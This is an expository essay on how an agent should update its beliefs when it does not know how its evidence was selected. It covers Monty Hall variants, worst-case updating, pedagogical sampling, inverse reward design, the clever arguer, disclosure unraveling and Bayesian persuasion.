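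Even so, dilation seems to conflict with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good showed that an agent who maximises expected value never does worse, on average, by looking at free evidence before deciding. Let V(a, x) be the expected value of action a after report x. Deciding without looking is worth

max over a of [ the sum over x of P(x) × V(a, x) ],

and looking first is worth

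the sum over x of P(x) × [ max over a of V(a, x) ].

The second amount can't be smaller, because an agent who looks can still take the same action after every report.

Suppose the contestant is blindfolded, and the host offers her "the other closed door" for $6,000 without saying which one it is. Switching wins with probability 2/3 for every q. Liell-Cock and Staton's software gives the same result when they leave the host's bias completely open. The offer is worth $14,000 to her, so she accepts. If she takes off the blindfold and sees door 3 open, switching could be worth as little as $9,000 (if q = 1) and staying could be worth nothing (if q = 0). The two values always add up to $24,000, so tossing a fair coin to decide is worth $12,000 for every q. If she judges options by their worst case, she will toss the coin. She would do the same if she saw door 2 open, so she would pay almost $2,000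 to keep the blindfold on.

Grünwald and Halpern's *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) gives an example where the observation can be ignored. An agent must predict whether a quantity is 0 or 1 and knows that it is 1 with probability 2/3. The agent also sees a signal whose connection with the quantity is unknown. An agent who ignores the signal predicts 1 and is wrong a third of the time, whereas one who conditions on it and guards against the worst case guesses at random and is wrong half the time.

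One reply is that Good's proof assumes a single probability distribution, and the theorem still holds for each fixed value of q. The contestant loses money because she fears a host with q = 1 when door 3 opens and a host with q = 0 when door 2 opens, though no host can have both values of q.

Another reply is that the worst-case rule for decisions is at fault. Under Walley's own criterion, as under de Cooman and Zaffalon's, one action ranks above another only if it does better under every distribution. Grünwald and Halpern report that conditioning is the only correct way to update under this criterion. The criterion doesn't require the contestant to toss the coin, but it allows her to, so she may still lose the $2,000.

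She can protect herself by choosing a complete plan before any door opens and keeping to it. One possible plan is to ignore which door opens, so the best plan guarantees her at least as much as the blindfold does. Once door 3 is open, though, abandoning the plan will rank higher under the worst-case rule, so she needs a reason to keep to it.

### The best worst case

Van Ommen and colleagues study plans of this kind and aim for a single probability after each report. They model the problem as a game between a quizmaster and a contestant, who both know the prior and the list of possible reports. The quizmaster chooses a reporting procedure that never produces false reports. The contestant doesn't see the procedure and chooses which probabilities to announce after each report. A *loss function* then scores her announcement against the true world. She tries to minimize the expected loss, and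 he tries to maximize it.

With *logarithmic loss*, the score is minus the logarithm of the probability that she gave to the true world. Suppose she gives door 1 probability s and the other closed door 1 − s, whichever door he opens. The car is behind door 1 a third of the time, so her expected loss is

−(1/3) ln s − (2/3) ln(1 − s).

This doesn't contain q, so the host can't affect it. It is smallest at s = 1/3, where it is 0.64, compared with 0.69 for the naive answer of 1/2. Making s depend on which door he opens would only help the host, because whenever the car was behind door 1, he could open the door that led her to give door 1 the lower probability.

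*Brier loss* adds up the squared differences between the announced probabilities and the truth, counting the true world as 1 and the others as 0. It also gives door 1 a probability of 1/3 in Monty Hall. But van Ommen and colleagues found a very similar game in which the two loss functions disagree. Their game replaces door 3 with two smaller doors, each hiding the car with probability 1/6. The host must open either door 2 or both small doors. Under logarithmic loss, door 1 still gets 1/3 whichever he opens. Under Brier loss, it gets about 0.38 if he opens the small doors and 0.28 if he opens door 2.

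Logarithmic loss depends only on the probability given to the true world, while Brier loss also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. If the car is behind door 1, her Brier loss is smaller when she has divided the remaining probability between two doors than when she has put it all on one. Under Brier loss, she therefore has to give door 1 different probabilities after the two reports so that the host gains nothing by choosing one report over the other. A uniform prior on the host's habits would give 1/3 in this game whatever the loss function, so its agreement with the worst-case plan in Monty Hall is partly a coincidence.

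Van Ommen and colleagues work out when the choice of loss function makes no difference. Within a broad class of loss functions that treat all worlds alike, the choice never matters if every report leaves just two worlds possible, or if every report excludes just one. Monty Hall meets both conditions. A more general condition on how the reports overlap, taken from matroid theory, is also sufficient. Every other game, except those that reduce to simpler ones, has some prior for which the quizmaster's best procedure under logarithmic loss differs from the best one under Brier loss.

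The solution follows a pattern they call *reverse CAR* in games where the loss function doesn't matter, and in every game under logarithmic loss. This pattern swaps the roles of reports and worlds in CAR, so a world has the same probability after every report that is compatible with it and that the quizmaster uses. For example, door 1 has probability 1/3 whichever door the quizmaster opens. In their die puzzle, 1 and 2 have probability 1/3 each after the announcement "1, 2, 3 or 4", and 3 and 4 have 1/6 each. The numbers 3 and 4 also have probability 1/6 each after "3, 4, 5 or 6".

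One objection to this approach is that few sources try to be as unhelpful as possible. Van Ommen and colleagues agree, citing a newspaper that chooses its stories to increase sales. They defend the approach because it keeps the expected loss below a known limit, whatever the procedure. But that limit applies to the average over all reports, and the probability can be wrong for the report received. If q = 1, the true probability of door 1 is 1/2 when door 3 opens and 0 when door 2 opens, so an answer of 1/3 is wrong in both cases. Van Ommen and colleagues leave open how much the contestant gives up by being this careful with a source that isn't hostile.

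Grünwald and Halpern argue that whether the agent should stick to her plan once a door is open depends on when her opponent, a bookmaker, picks a distribution from her credal set. If the bookmaker picks before the observation, the plan that was best in advance is still best afterwards. If the bookmaker picks after seeing the observation, the agent should condition every distribution in the set on it and choose the action that does best against the worst of them. In that case the observation also helps the bookmaker, possibly more than it helps the agent, which is why she can end up worse off.

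The first game describes the Monty Hall problem better, because the host's habits exist before he opens a door. The contestant should therefore pay the $6,000 and switch, for an average of $14,000 whatever q is. Tossing the coin makes sense only if someone could choose q after the host had opened door 3.

### Relaxing the assumption of ignorability

In applied work, researchers often first assume that the procedure is ignorable. They can then use a *sensitivity analysis* to measure how far the conclusion moves as they relax this assumption. When two worlds remain possible, the agent can suppose that the report is up to k times as probable in either world as in the other. If the naive update gives odds of O, the true odds lie between O/k and O × k. The procedure is ignorable when k = 1, and the odds could be anything if k has no limit.

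The contestant's naive update gives odds of 1 to 1 between doors 1 and 2. The rules of the game exclude the half of the range that favors door 1, because the host is certain to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2 and can't be more likely than that to open it if the car is behind door 1.

| Report at most this many times as probable with the car behind door 2 | Lowest q | Probability of door 1 |
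|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignorable) | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 to 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 to 0.50 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 to 0.50 |

At k = 1, staying is worth $15,000 and switching $9,000, so the contestant should keep her door. The advantage of staying disappears at k = 1.5 if q is as low as the limit allows, so a fairly small departure from ignorability could undermine her conclusion. It would be more trustworthy if it held up to k = 5.

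A reader who disagrees about k can use the method to find the answer that follows from their own view, but the reports don't show which k is realistic. The starting point can also be mistaken for a central estimate. In Monty Hall, the starting value of 0.50 is the highest that any host allows, so presenting it with errors on both sides would misdescribe the uncertainty.

Zaffalon and Miranda relax the assumption for only some of the data. The agent sorts the missing values into those missing at random and those missing for unknown reasons, then uses ordinary probabilities for the first group and tries every possible value for the second. In the example of the smoker, suppose only the tuberculosis result is missing for unknown reasons. Trying both possible results puts the probability of lung cancer between 0.10 and 0.69. If instead tuberculosis is missing at random and the reasons are unknown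 for bronchitis and shortness of breath, the range is 0.41 to 0.86. A doctor who wanted a firmer diagnosis would therefore learn most about the lower limit by finding out why the tuberculosis result is missing.

### Which response suits which decision

An agent should first check whether the unknown part of the procedure affects the decision. In the usual game it doesn't, because switching is at least as good as staying for every q, so the contestant can act without settling what to believe about door 1. With the $6,000 fee it does, and information about the host, such as what he did in earlier games, may help her more than a better way of handling her ignorance.

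A prior is most useful when the agent has some evidence about the source, or will deal with it many times and sometimes learn the truth. Seeing door 3 opened in eight of ten revealed games was enough to change the contestant's decision. The other methods don't use such a record unless she first uses it to narrow the range of q.

The full interval suits an agent that can postpone the decision or pass it to someone else. A diagnostic system that can't choose between cancer and no cancer can request another test, while one that reports 0.646 may give the impression that no test is needed. The interval is of little help to an agent that must act immediately, unless the same action is best for every value in it.

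The worst-case plan suits an agent that must apply a fixed rule to many reports from a source with unknown motives. Its guarantee holds even if the source knows the rule. The agent should choose the plan before the reports arrive and score it by the consequences of its errors. Van Ommen and colleagues show that for a gambler who repeatedly reinvests all winnings, logarithmic loss is the right measure whatever the payoffs.

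Sensitivity analysis is best suited to publishing results for readers who disagree about the source. The most useful figure to report is the value of k at which the recommended action changes, because readers can then judge whether a departure that large is plausible in their own setting.

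## Learning from examples and rewards chosen by a helpful source

An agent may know little about a source's habits but a good deal about its aims. A teacher who wants to be understood will prefer some examples to others, so a learner who knows this aim can work out how the teacher chooses examples. The learner can then draw stronger conclusions from an example than someone who came across it by accident.

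### Three multiples of ten

Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* describes a game with the numbers from 1 to 100. A program accepts the numbers that fit a hidden rule, and the learner sees a few accepted numbers and has to say which others fit. If the learner sees 60, 80 and 10, the naive update keeps the rules "multiples of ten" and "even numbers" in their prior proportions, because all three numbers fit both.

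If the program draws each example at random from the numbers that fit its rule, allowing repeats, the three examples favour "multiples of ten" over "even numbers". There are 10 multiples of ten and 50 even numbers, so the probability of the examples is (1/10)^3 under the first rule and (1/50)^3 under the second, a likelihood ratio of 5^3 = 125. Tenenbaum's *size principle* is that, among rules consistent with the examples, those that fit fewer numbers make the examples more probable, and this advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Even a learner who initially thought "even numbers" ten times as likely would end up with odds of 12.5 to 1 for "multiples of ten".

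Now suppose someone picks three numbers without regard to the rule, and the program only reports that they fit. The probability of picking 60, 80 and 10 is (1/100)^3 under either rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The report is equally probable under every rule compatible with it, so the CAR condition holds and the naive update is correct. Psychologists call this procedure *weak sampling* and the earlier one *strong sampling*.

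Tenenbaum tested eight people who knew that the examples were random numbers that fit the rule. After seeing only the number 60, they gave most other numbers fairly similar chances of fitting. After seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, they rated almost every number near 0 or 1, depending on whether it was a multiple of ten. A Bayesian model with strong sampling explained 91% of the variation in their ratings. A version with weak sampling explained 74%, because it couldn't reproduce this shift toward 0 and 1. *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (Fernbach, 2006) found that people followed the size principle more often when strong sampling was explicit, but not consistently.

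### Examples chosen for their effect

Strong sampling treats all fitting examples alike, whereas a teacher looks for the ones that will help. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe teacher and learner with a pair of equations, where d is a set of examples and h a rule:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

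The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". In the first equation, the teacher favours examples that would make the learner believe the right rule. The teacher picks at random among the examples that fit when α = 0, and uses only the best ones when α is very large. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1. The second equation is the full update, with the teacher's choice as the reporting procedure. Each equation depends on the other, so the researchers start with a teacher who picks at random, work out what the learner would believe, then what the teacher would choose, and repeat until the answers stop changing.

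The smallest example is a game on a line with three positions. A rule covers an unbroken run of positions, so there are six possible rules. The teacher picks two positions and says whether each is in or out of the rule. If the learner hears "1 is in, 3 is out", the rule could be "only 1" or "1 and 2". If the teacher picked the positions at random, each of these two rules has probability 1/2.

A teacher with "only 1" in mind has better options than "1 is in, 3 is out", because either "1 is in, 2 is out" or "2 and 3 are out" would identify the rule. The learner's belief in the right rule would be 1 after either of these pairs and 1/2 after "1 is in, 3 is out". The teacher chooses pairs in proportion to that belief, so it gives the ambiguous pair with probability 0.5/(1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1/5. A teacher with "1 and 2" in mind has no pair that identifies the rule and gives each of the three true pairs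 with probability 1/3. After seeing "1 is in, 3 is out", the learner therefore gives "1 and 2" a probability of (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/5) = 5/8.

| Teacher | Gives the pair if the rule is "only 1" | Gives the pair if the rule is "1 and 2" | Learner's probability for "1 and 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| After one round | 1/5 | 1/3 | 0.63 |
| After two rounds | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
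| In the limit | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the limit, the pair works like a code for "1 and 2", which the learner can decode only by reasoning as far as the teacher did. If the teacher stops after one round of reasoning and the learner continues to the limit, the learner will be certain of "1 and 2" when the correct probability is 5/8.

Shafto and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version on 73 students, using rectangles on a board. Students acting as teachers strongly preferred corners for points inside the rectangle, and put nearly all points outside it close to its edge. Students who believed a teacher had chosen the points tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners. Students who had picked the points themselves and asked whether they were inside did not tend to do this.

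Linguists model conversation with a similar recursion. *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) illustrates it with a dog owner who says "my pet barks" instead of "my pet is a mammal", and extends it to speakers whose interests differ from the listener's.

### A stated reward as evidence

Researchers have applied the same reasoning to AI systems that must infer what people want. Many such systems maximise a *reward function*, a formula that scores their behaviour. A designer who writes one usually has particular situations in mind and may overlook others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat the stated reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that

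P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the average true reward of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment. The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that should reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain no lava, and her stated reward doesn't account for it. To put simple numbers on this, suppose the robot can take a dirt route or a grass route in training. The route Alice truly prefers is worth 1 to her, and the other is worth 0. Lava is either harmless or disastrous. This makes four possible true rewards, equally probable at first, and Alice can state any of them. Let β be 2.

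Alice states "prefer dirt, ignore lava". Two of her four possible statements send the robot along the dirt route and two along the grass route. Whether or not lava is disastrous, the probability of this statement is e^2/(2e^2 + 2) = 0.44 if she prefers dirt and 1/(2e^2 + 2) = 0.06 if she prefers grass. The robot should now be 88% confident that she prefers dirt, but its probability that lava is disastrous stays at 1/2. A robot that took the stated reward literally would drive through lava to save time.

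Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran simulations in which lava covered 5% of the test map. Their robot sampled plausible true rewards, planned for the worst of them, and entered lava less often than one that maximised the stated reward. This held even when the robot had no lava detector, though all methods did worse when a classifier that had never seen lava sorted the terrain first. The same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The experiments used no human designers, so they don't show whether people's mistakes follow the formula.

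### Feedback as a choice among options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the idea to many kinds of feedback. They treat each as a choice c from a set C of options that the person had. If r is the true reward and ψ(c) is the robot behaviour that option c stands for, then

P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / [the sum over all c′ in C of exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))].

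When a person compares two behaviours, the set of options C contains just those two. When a person demonstrates a task, C contains every path they could have taken. When a designer states a reward, C contains every reward they could have written.

Some of these options are easy to overlook. Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug on an errand, and its owner switches it off. Three hypotheses start out equally probable: the owner wants the errand done and doesn't mind about the rug, wants it done but the rug must stay clean, or doesn't want it done. Crossing is worth 2 under the first hypothesis and −3 under the other two. Stopping is worth 0, and β is 1. Perhaps the owner could also have pushed the robot onto a detour around the rug, which is worth 1 if the errand is wanted and −3 if it isn't.

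| What the owner wants | P(off) without the detour option | Posterior | P(off) with the detour option | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errand done, rug unimportant | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Errand done, rug kept clean | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| No errand | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

If the owner could only stop the robot or leave it alone, being switched off doesn't help the robot distinguish between the last two hypotheses. If the owner could also have pushed the robot, an owner who only cared about the rug would probably have done that. Jeon and colleagues suggest that robots should learn from which kind of feedback a person chooses. They also warn that a robot usually can't observe which options the person had, and may infer the wrong reward if it assumes the wrong options.

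### Taking people literally or as teachers

A person who demonstrates a task may simply be doing it or may also be trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which of these is safer for a robot to assume. In their example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and must learn whether they may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person picks grass or pavement with equal probability, while a teaching person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

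Suppose two robots each start with a probability of 1/2 that grass is allowed, then see someone on the pavement. The robot that assumes the person is literal raises its probability that grass is forbidden to 2/3, and the robot that assumes the person is teaching raises it to 1. The table gives each robot's average Brier loss, which is 0 for a robot that is always certain and right.

| | Person is literal | Person is teaching |
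|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes a literal person | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Robot assumes a teaching person | 0.50 | 0 |

If the person is teaching, the wrong assumption increases the robot's loss by 0.11, because the robot is less confident than it could be. If the person is literal, the wrong assumption increases the loss by 0.17, because the robot is sometimes certain of something false. Under logarithmic loss, this second increase would be infinite.

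Milli and Dragan prove that the four outcomes always come in this order, from best to worst, when robot and person share the same goal:

1. The person teaches and the robot assumes teaching.
2. The person teaches and the robot assumes a literal person.
3. The person is literal and the robot assumes so.
4. The person is literal and the robot assumes teaching.

If the person is teaching, a robot that assumes so does at least as well as one that takes the person literally, because it responds as well as possible to a teaching person. A literal robot does at least as well with a teaching person as with a literal one, because the teaching person is teaching a robot that takes them literally and does this at least as well as a literal person would. If the person is literal, a literal robot does at least as well as one that assumes teaching, because it responds as well as possible to a literal person.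 The literal assumption therefore has the better worst case. The proof doesn't determine how large the gaps are, so a robot that is confident it has a teacher may still do better to assume teaching.

The experiment gives a stronger reason for caution. Milli and Dragan used demonstrations by 60 people from an experiment that Ho, Littman and colleagues reported in *Showing versus Doing* (2016). Participants moved through grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or penalised, so a robot had to choose among eight possible reward functions. Some participants only earned points for themselves, while others knew that a learner would see their demonstration. The robot that assumed teaching did significantly worse with people who were only earning points than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. Even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that assumed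 teaching did slightly worse than the literal robot, though not significantly.

One reason is that people differ. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of participants in the first group, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those in the second. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% of people followed the teaching model, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. But at 90%, the robot that assumed teaching would still have been more accurate than the literal robot, so real people must also depart from the teaching model in other ways.

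Giving the robot a model that predicted people's behaviour better didn't help it infer their goals. Milli and Dragan explain why with a small data set in which one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as another does, but gives all the true goals together a probability of 0.125, against 0.148 for the other model. The first model is better at predicting how often people perform an action that only one goal could explain. Because that action already identifies the goal, predicting its frequency adds nothing to the inference.

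### Models of feedback in 2026

Developers of language models now use comparisons on a large scale. People choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns from their choices, usually with the two-option case of the formula above. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the standard version assumes all labelers share the same preference mechanism. A common extension gives each person a separate β but keeps it fixed across contexts. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β with each piece of feedback, so that a choice likely to reflect a cognitive bias can count for less.

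The formula is still in use. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and the off switch. But *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when people compare decisions, they judge each by how close it comes to the best available alternative rather than by the sum of its realised rewards. Jeon and colleagues had already made a related point, that people praise or punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations.

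Researchers still disagree about how much teaching to assume. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses a block-building game in which a robot that treats the person's move as ordinary action can't raise its belief in one goal above a certain ceiling. A robot that treats the move as a signal can exceed that ceiling, and completes the goal even if it initially gave that goal a probability below 1/3. This result holds in the limit where the person is perfectly rational, and Milli and Dragan's data give reason to doubt that it would hold for real people.

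Another approach is to improve the teaching. Milli and Dragan suggested building robots that are easier to teach. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) has the robot tell the teacher what it currently believes, choosing the statement that best corrects the teacher's beliefs about what the robot knows. An earlier human study found that people taught more informatively after receiving such statements, provided the robot allowed for possible biases in how they judged its knowledge.

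Few of these models have been tested much on real people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-learning research from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested on people other than their authors. In the paper's own experiment, participants often gave different ratings to behaviours that earned similar rewards, while simulated raters did not. Simulated raters follow rules written by their programmers, so tests that use only simulated raters can't show whether people choose their feedback differently.

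## Reports chosen to persuade or mislead

A helpful source chooses examples that lead the agent to the truth. A salesman or a lawyer may want the agent to believe a particular claim whether or not it is true.

### The clever arguer

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell a closed box that may contain a diamond. The arguer cannot lie but can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds do have blue stamps more often than empty ones. If he has enough such signs to choose from, he can lead a listener who updates on each bare fact to believe almost anything.

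Suppose there are three possible signs that a box holds a diamond. Each is present with probability 2/3 if the box holds a diamond and 1/3 if it is empty. The listener starts with a probability of 1/2 for the diamond. The arguer mentions the signs that are present, one at a time and in random order, until he has mentioned them all.

| Signs mentioned | Naive update | Full update while he is still talking | Full update once he stops |
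|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The first sign raises the probability only to 0.58, because 19 out of 27 empty boxes also have at least one sign. If the arguer stops after two signs, the listener learns that the third is missing. Yudkowsky wrote in the discussion below the essay that belief rises as the arguer talks and drops when he reaches his conclusion. If lightning struck the arguer mid-speech, the listener would have no reason to lower that belief. Another participant added that people usually begin with their best points, so a series of weak ones counts against the arguer's conclusion even before he stops.

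In the table, a listener who hears only one favourable sign lowers their probability from 0.50 to 0.33. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) explains it by proposing that the listener suspects the speaker is trying to persuade them. Such a speaker would have used stronger evidence if there had been any.

Yudkowsky also warns against using this reasoning to dismiss every unwelcome argument. The blue stamp is still evidence, and someone who already knows the best arguments for their own side learns nothing new when an opponent leaves them out. A second arguer with the opposite aim also helps, because in the example this arguer would mention every missing sign and the listener would learn about all three. Yudkowsky considers two opposed arguers almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are two boxes, but less reliable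 on questions with many sides.

### How suspicion forces disclosure

Suppose a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality, and the seller has proof of its quality, whichever it is, with probability 0.8. The seller shows the proof only if the quality is high, so the seller is silent with probability 0.2 if the quality is high and always silent if it is low. A buyer who sees no proof should therefore put the probability of high quality at 0.2/(0.2 + 1) = 1/6, while a buyer who treats silence as no information would leave it at 1/2.

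If the seller is certain to have proof, silence reveals low quality. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom extended this to many levels of quality in 1981. Suppose quality is a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and every seller can prove theirs at no cost. If buyers assumed that silent sellers had an average quality of 3, sellers with a 4 or 5 would disclose. The remaining sellers would average 2, so those with a 3 would disclose. That would leave an average of 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would disclose too. Only sellers with a 1 have no reason to disclose. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

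*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves the result in a more general setting, where the salesman has many pieces of data and may be vague but may not lie. The salesman can always reveal everything, so in equilibrium the buyer's estimate after the report is never below the estimate that full disclosure would produce. But the two must be equal on average, since an agent's expected future estimate equals its current one. So the estimate after the report can't be higher either, which means the report must reveal everything that matters to the buyer. Milgrom credits Grossman with essentially the same argument.

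In this equilibrium, the buyer draws the least favourable conclusion that fits the report. If the salesman says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer assumes it only just meets it. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k facts. The salesman then reports the k best, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those reported.

The proof assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers withhold information that wouldn't affect their firms' future earnings. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that unraveling stops in Dye's setting because the source may have no evidence and can't prove that it has none.

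Suppose each seller in the five-number example has proof with probability 0.8 and otherwise has nothing to show. If sellers hide a 1 or a 2, silence can arise in three ways: there is no proof (probability 0.2, average quality 3), or the seller is hiding a 1 or a 2 (probability 0.16 each). The average quality after silence is

(0.2 × 3 + 0.16 × 1 + 0.16 × 2) / 0.52 = 2.08.

A seller with a 2 therefore does slightly better by staying silent, and a seller with a 3 does better by disclosing. If each seller had proof with probability 0.9, only those with a 1 would hide it, and the average among silent sellers would be 1.71.

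Unraveling can also stop because proof costs money, and a seller whose quality is only slightly better than the silent sellers' won't pay for it. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) studies sellers who hold an accurate but possibly outdated observation. The difference in value between one age and the next shrinks as observations get older, so any cost of certification, however small, prevents full disclosure. Another reason, examined in *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022), is that the buyer may have only a few options. Suppose she can take one item or none and buys if the average quality is at least 3. If every seller stays silent, the average is 3 and she buys. A seller with a 5 can't sell her more than one item, so he has no reason to disclose.

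### Silence in the laboratory

In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested unraveling with the same five numbers. In the main sessions, 324 people played 45 rounds in changing pairs. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either showed it to the receiver or stayed silent. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. Senders couldn't lie, and receivers knew that silence was the sender's choice. In theory, senders should always disclose a 2 or higher, and receivers should guess 1 when the sender is silent.

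| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders disclosed a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders disclosed a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders disclosed a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Average number when the sender was silent | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Receivers' average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Senders disclosed a 4 or 5 more than 90% of the time. Many hid a 2, which made sense because receivers without feedback guessed more than 2 on average when the sender stayed silent. When Jin and colleagues asked senders afterwards what receivers had guessed, the senders were accurate on average. But receivers underestimated how often senders disclosed a 2 or a 3, so they overestimated how often a silent sender had one of those numbers.

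Feedback after each round reduced the error. In the last 15 rounds, receivers with feedback guessed 1.50 on average after silence, when the true average was 1.46. Receivers with no feedback and fixed roles still guessed 2.18, when the true average was 1.59. Telling participants how often senders had disclosed each number made no significant difference. When the stakes were ten times higher, receivers lost about as much in percentage terms. The receivers resemble the people in Enke's experiments, who understood the selection procedure but overlooked the hidden numbers. Jin and colleagues conclude that voluntary disclosure may work for a cereal's crunchiness, which buyers learn by eating it, but less well for the cleanliness of a restaurant's kitchen.

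### Persuading a judge who knows the procedure

A receiver who makes no mistakes can still end up doing what the source wants. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show this with a source that can't hide anything it finds but can choose what to look for. In their example, a prosecutor and a judge agree that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge considers both kinds of wrong verdict equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is above 1/2, and she is assumed to convict at exactly 1/2 too. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He decides which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full outcome, and the judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation.

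The judge never convicts without an investigation, and she convicts 30% of the time when an investigation reveals the truth. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge gives each of these 60 a 1/2 probability of guilt and convicts them. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

He can't do better than 60%. The average of the judge's possible beliefs must equal her prior of 0.3, and each conviction requires a belief of at least 0.5, so the share of convictions is at most 0.3/0.5.

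Knowing the procedure keeps the judge's beliefs accurate. She expects half of the defendants she convicts to be guilty, and half of them are. On average, listening to the prosecutor also can't leave her worse off than ignoring him. If she believed every result, he could run an investigation that always pointed to guilt, and she would convict everyone. But knowing the procedure doesn't ensure that she learns anything useful. She reaches the right verdict in 70 of 100 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation. The prosecutor still gets twice as many convictions as there are guilty defendants.

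The prosecutor gains because the judge takes the same action over a range of beliefs. She acquits whether she puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 or at 0, so he loses nothing when an investigation lowers her belief. If he instead wanted to maximize a fine that she set in proportion to the probability of guilt, no investigation would raise the fine on average.

The prosecutor also needs the legal duty to report. Without it, and with no way to prove anything, he would say "guilty" every time and the judge would ignore him. Kamenica and Lin (2024) show in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* when a source benefits from committing to a reporting procedure. With finitely many worlds and actions, and apart from exceptional cases, the source benefits exactly when every best procedure sometimes gives different reports in the same world. The prosecutor's best investigation gives different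 results for equally innocent people, so he benefits. Likewise, a school that benefits from committing to a grading policy must prefer to grade unfairly, sometimes giving different grades to equally able students.

### Goodwill and incentives

The judge knew that the prosecutor always wanted a conviction. Most advisers also care to some degree about the person they advise. Oktar and colleagues, who extended the recursive model of conversation to such cases, describe the speaker's goal as a weighted average:

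speaker's goal = λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's own reward).

The weight λ measures goodwill, from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely selfless one. The speaker chooses a recommendation with probability proportional to exp(β × the expected value of this goal), as in the models of feedback. The listener makes a full update on the recommendation, using beliefs about λ and the speaker's incentives.

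Suppose two credit cards are equally likely to be the better one for the listener. The better card is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0. She will follow the advice, and β is 3. The table gives the probability that the recommended card is the better one, both when the speaker gets no bonus and when the speaker gets a bonus worth 1 for recommending that card.

| Speaker's goodwill (λ) | No bonus | Bonus |
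|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The bonus matters most when the adviser's goodwill is moderate, because a devoted friend would hardly let it affect the advice and a selfish stranger's advice was worth little to begin with.

*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* tested the model on 626 people. They read about advice on a credit card, a house or a medicine, from four kinds of adviser at four levels of incentive. In the credit card story, the adviser ranged from a stranger to a romantic partner, and the referral bonus ranged from nothing to $1,000. Average answers across the 16 combinations of adviser and incentive had correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 with the model's predictions. But a simple rule, goodwill minus incentive, fitted the individual answers at least as well.

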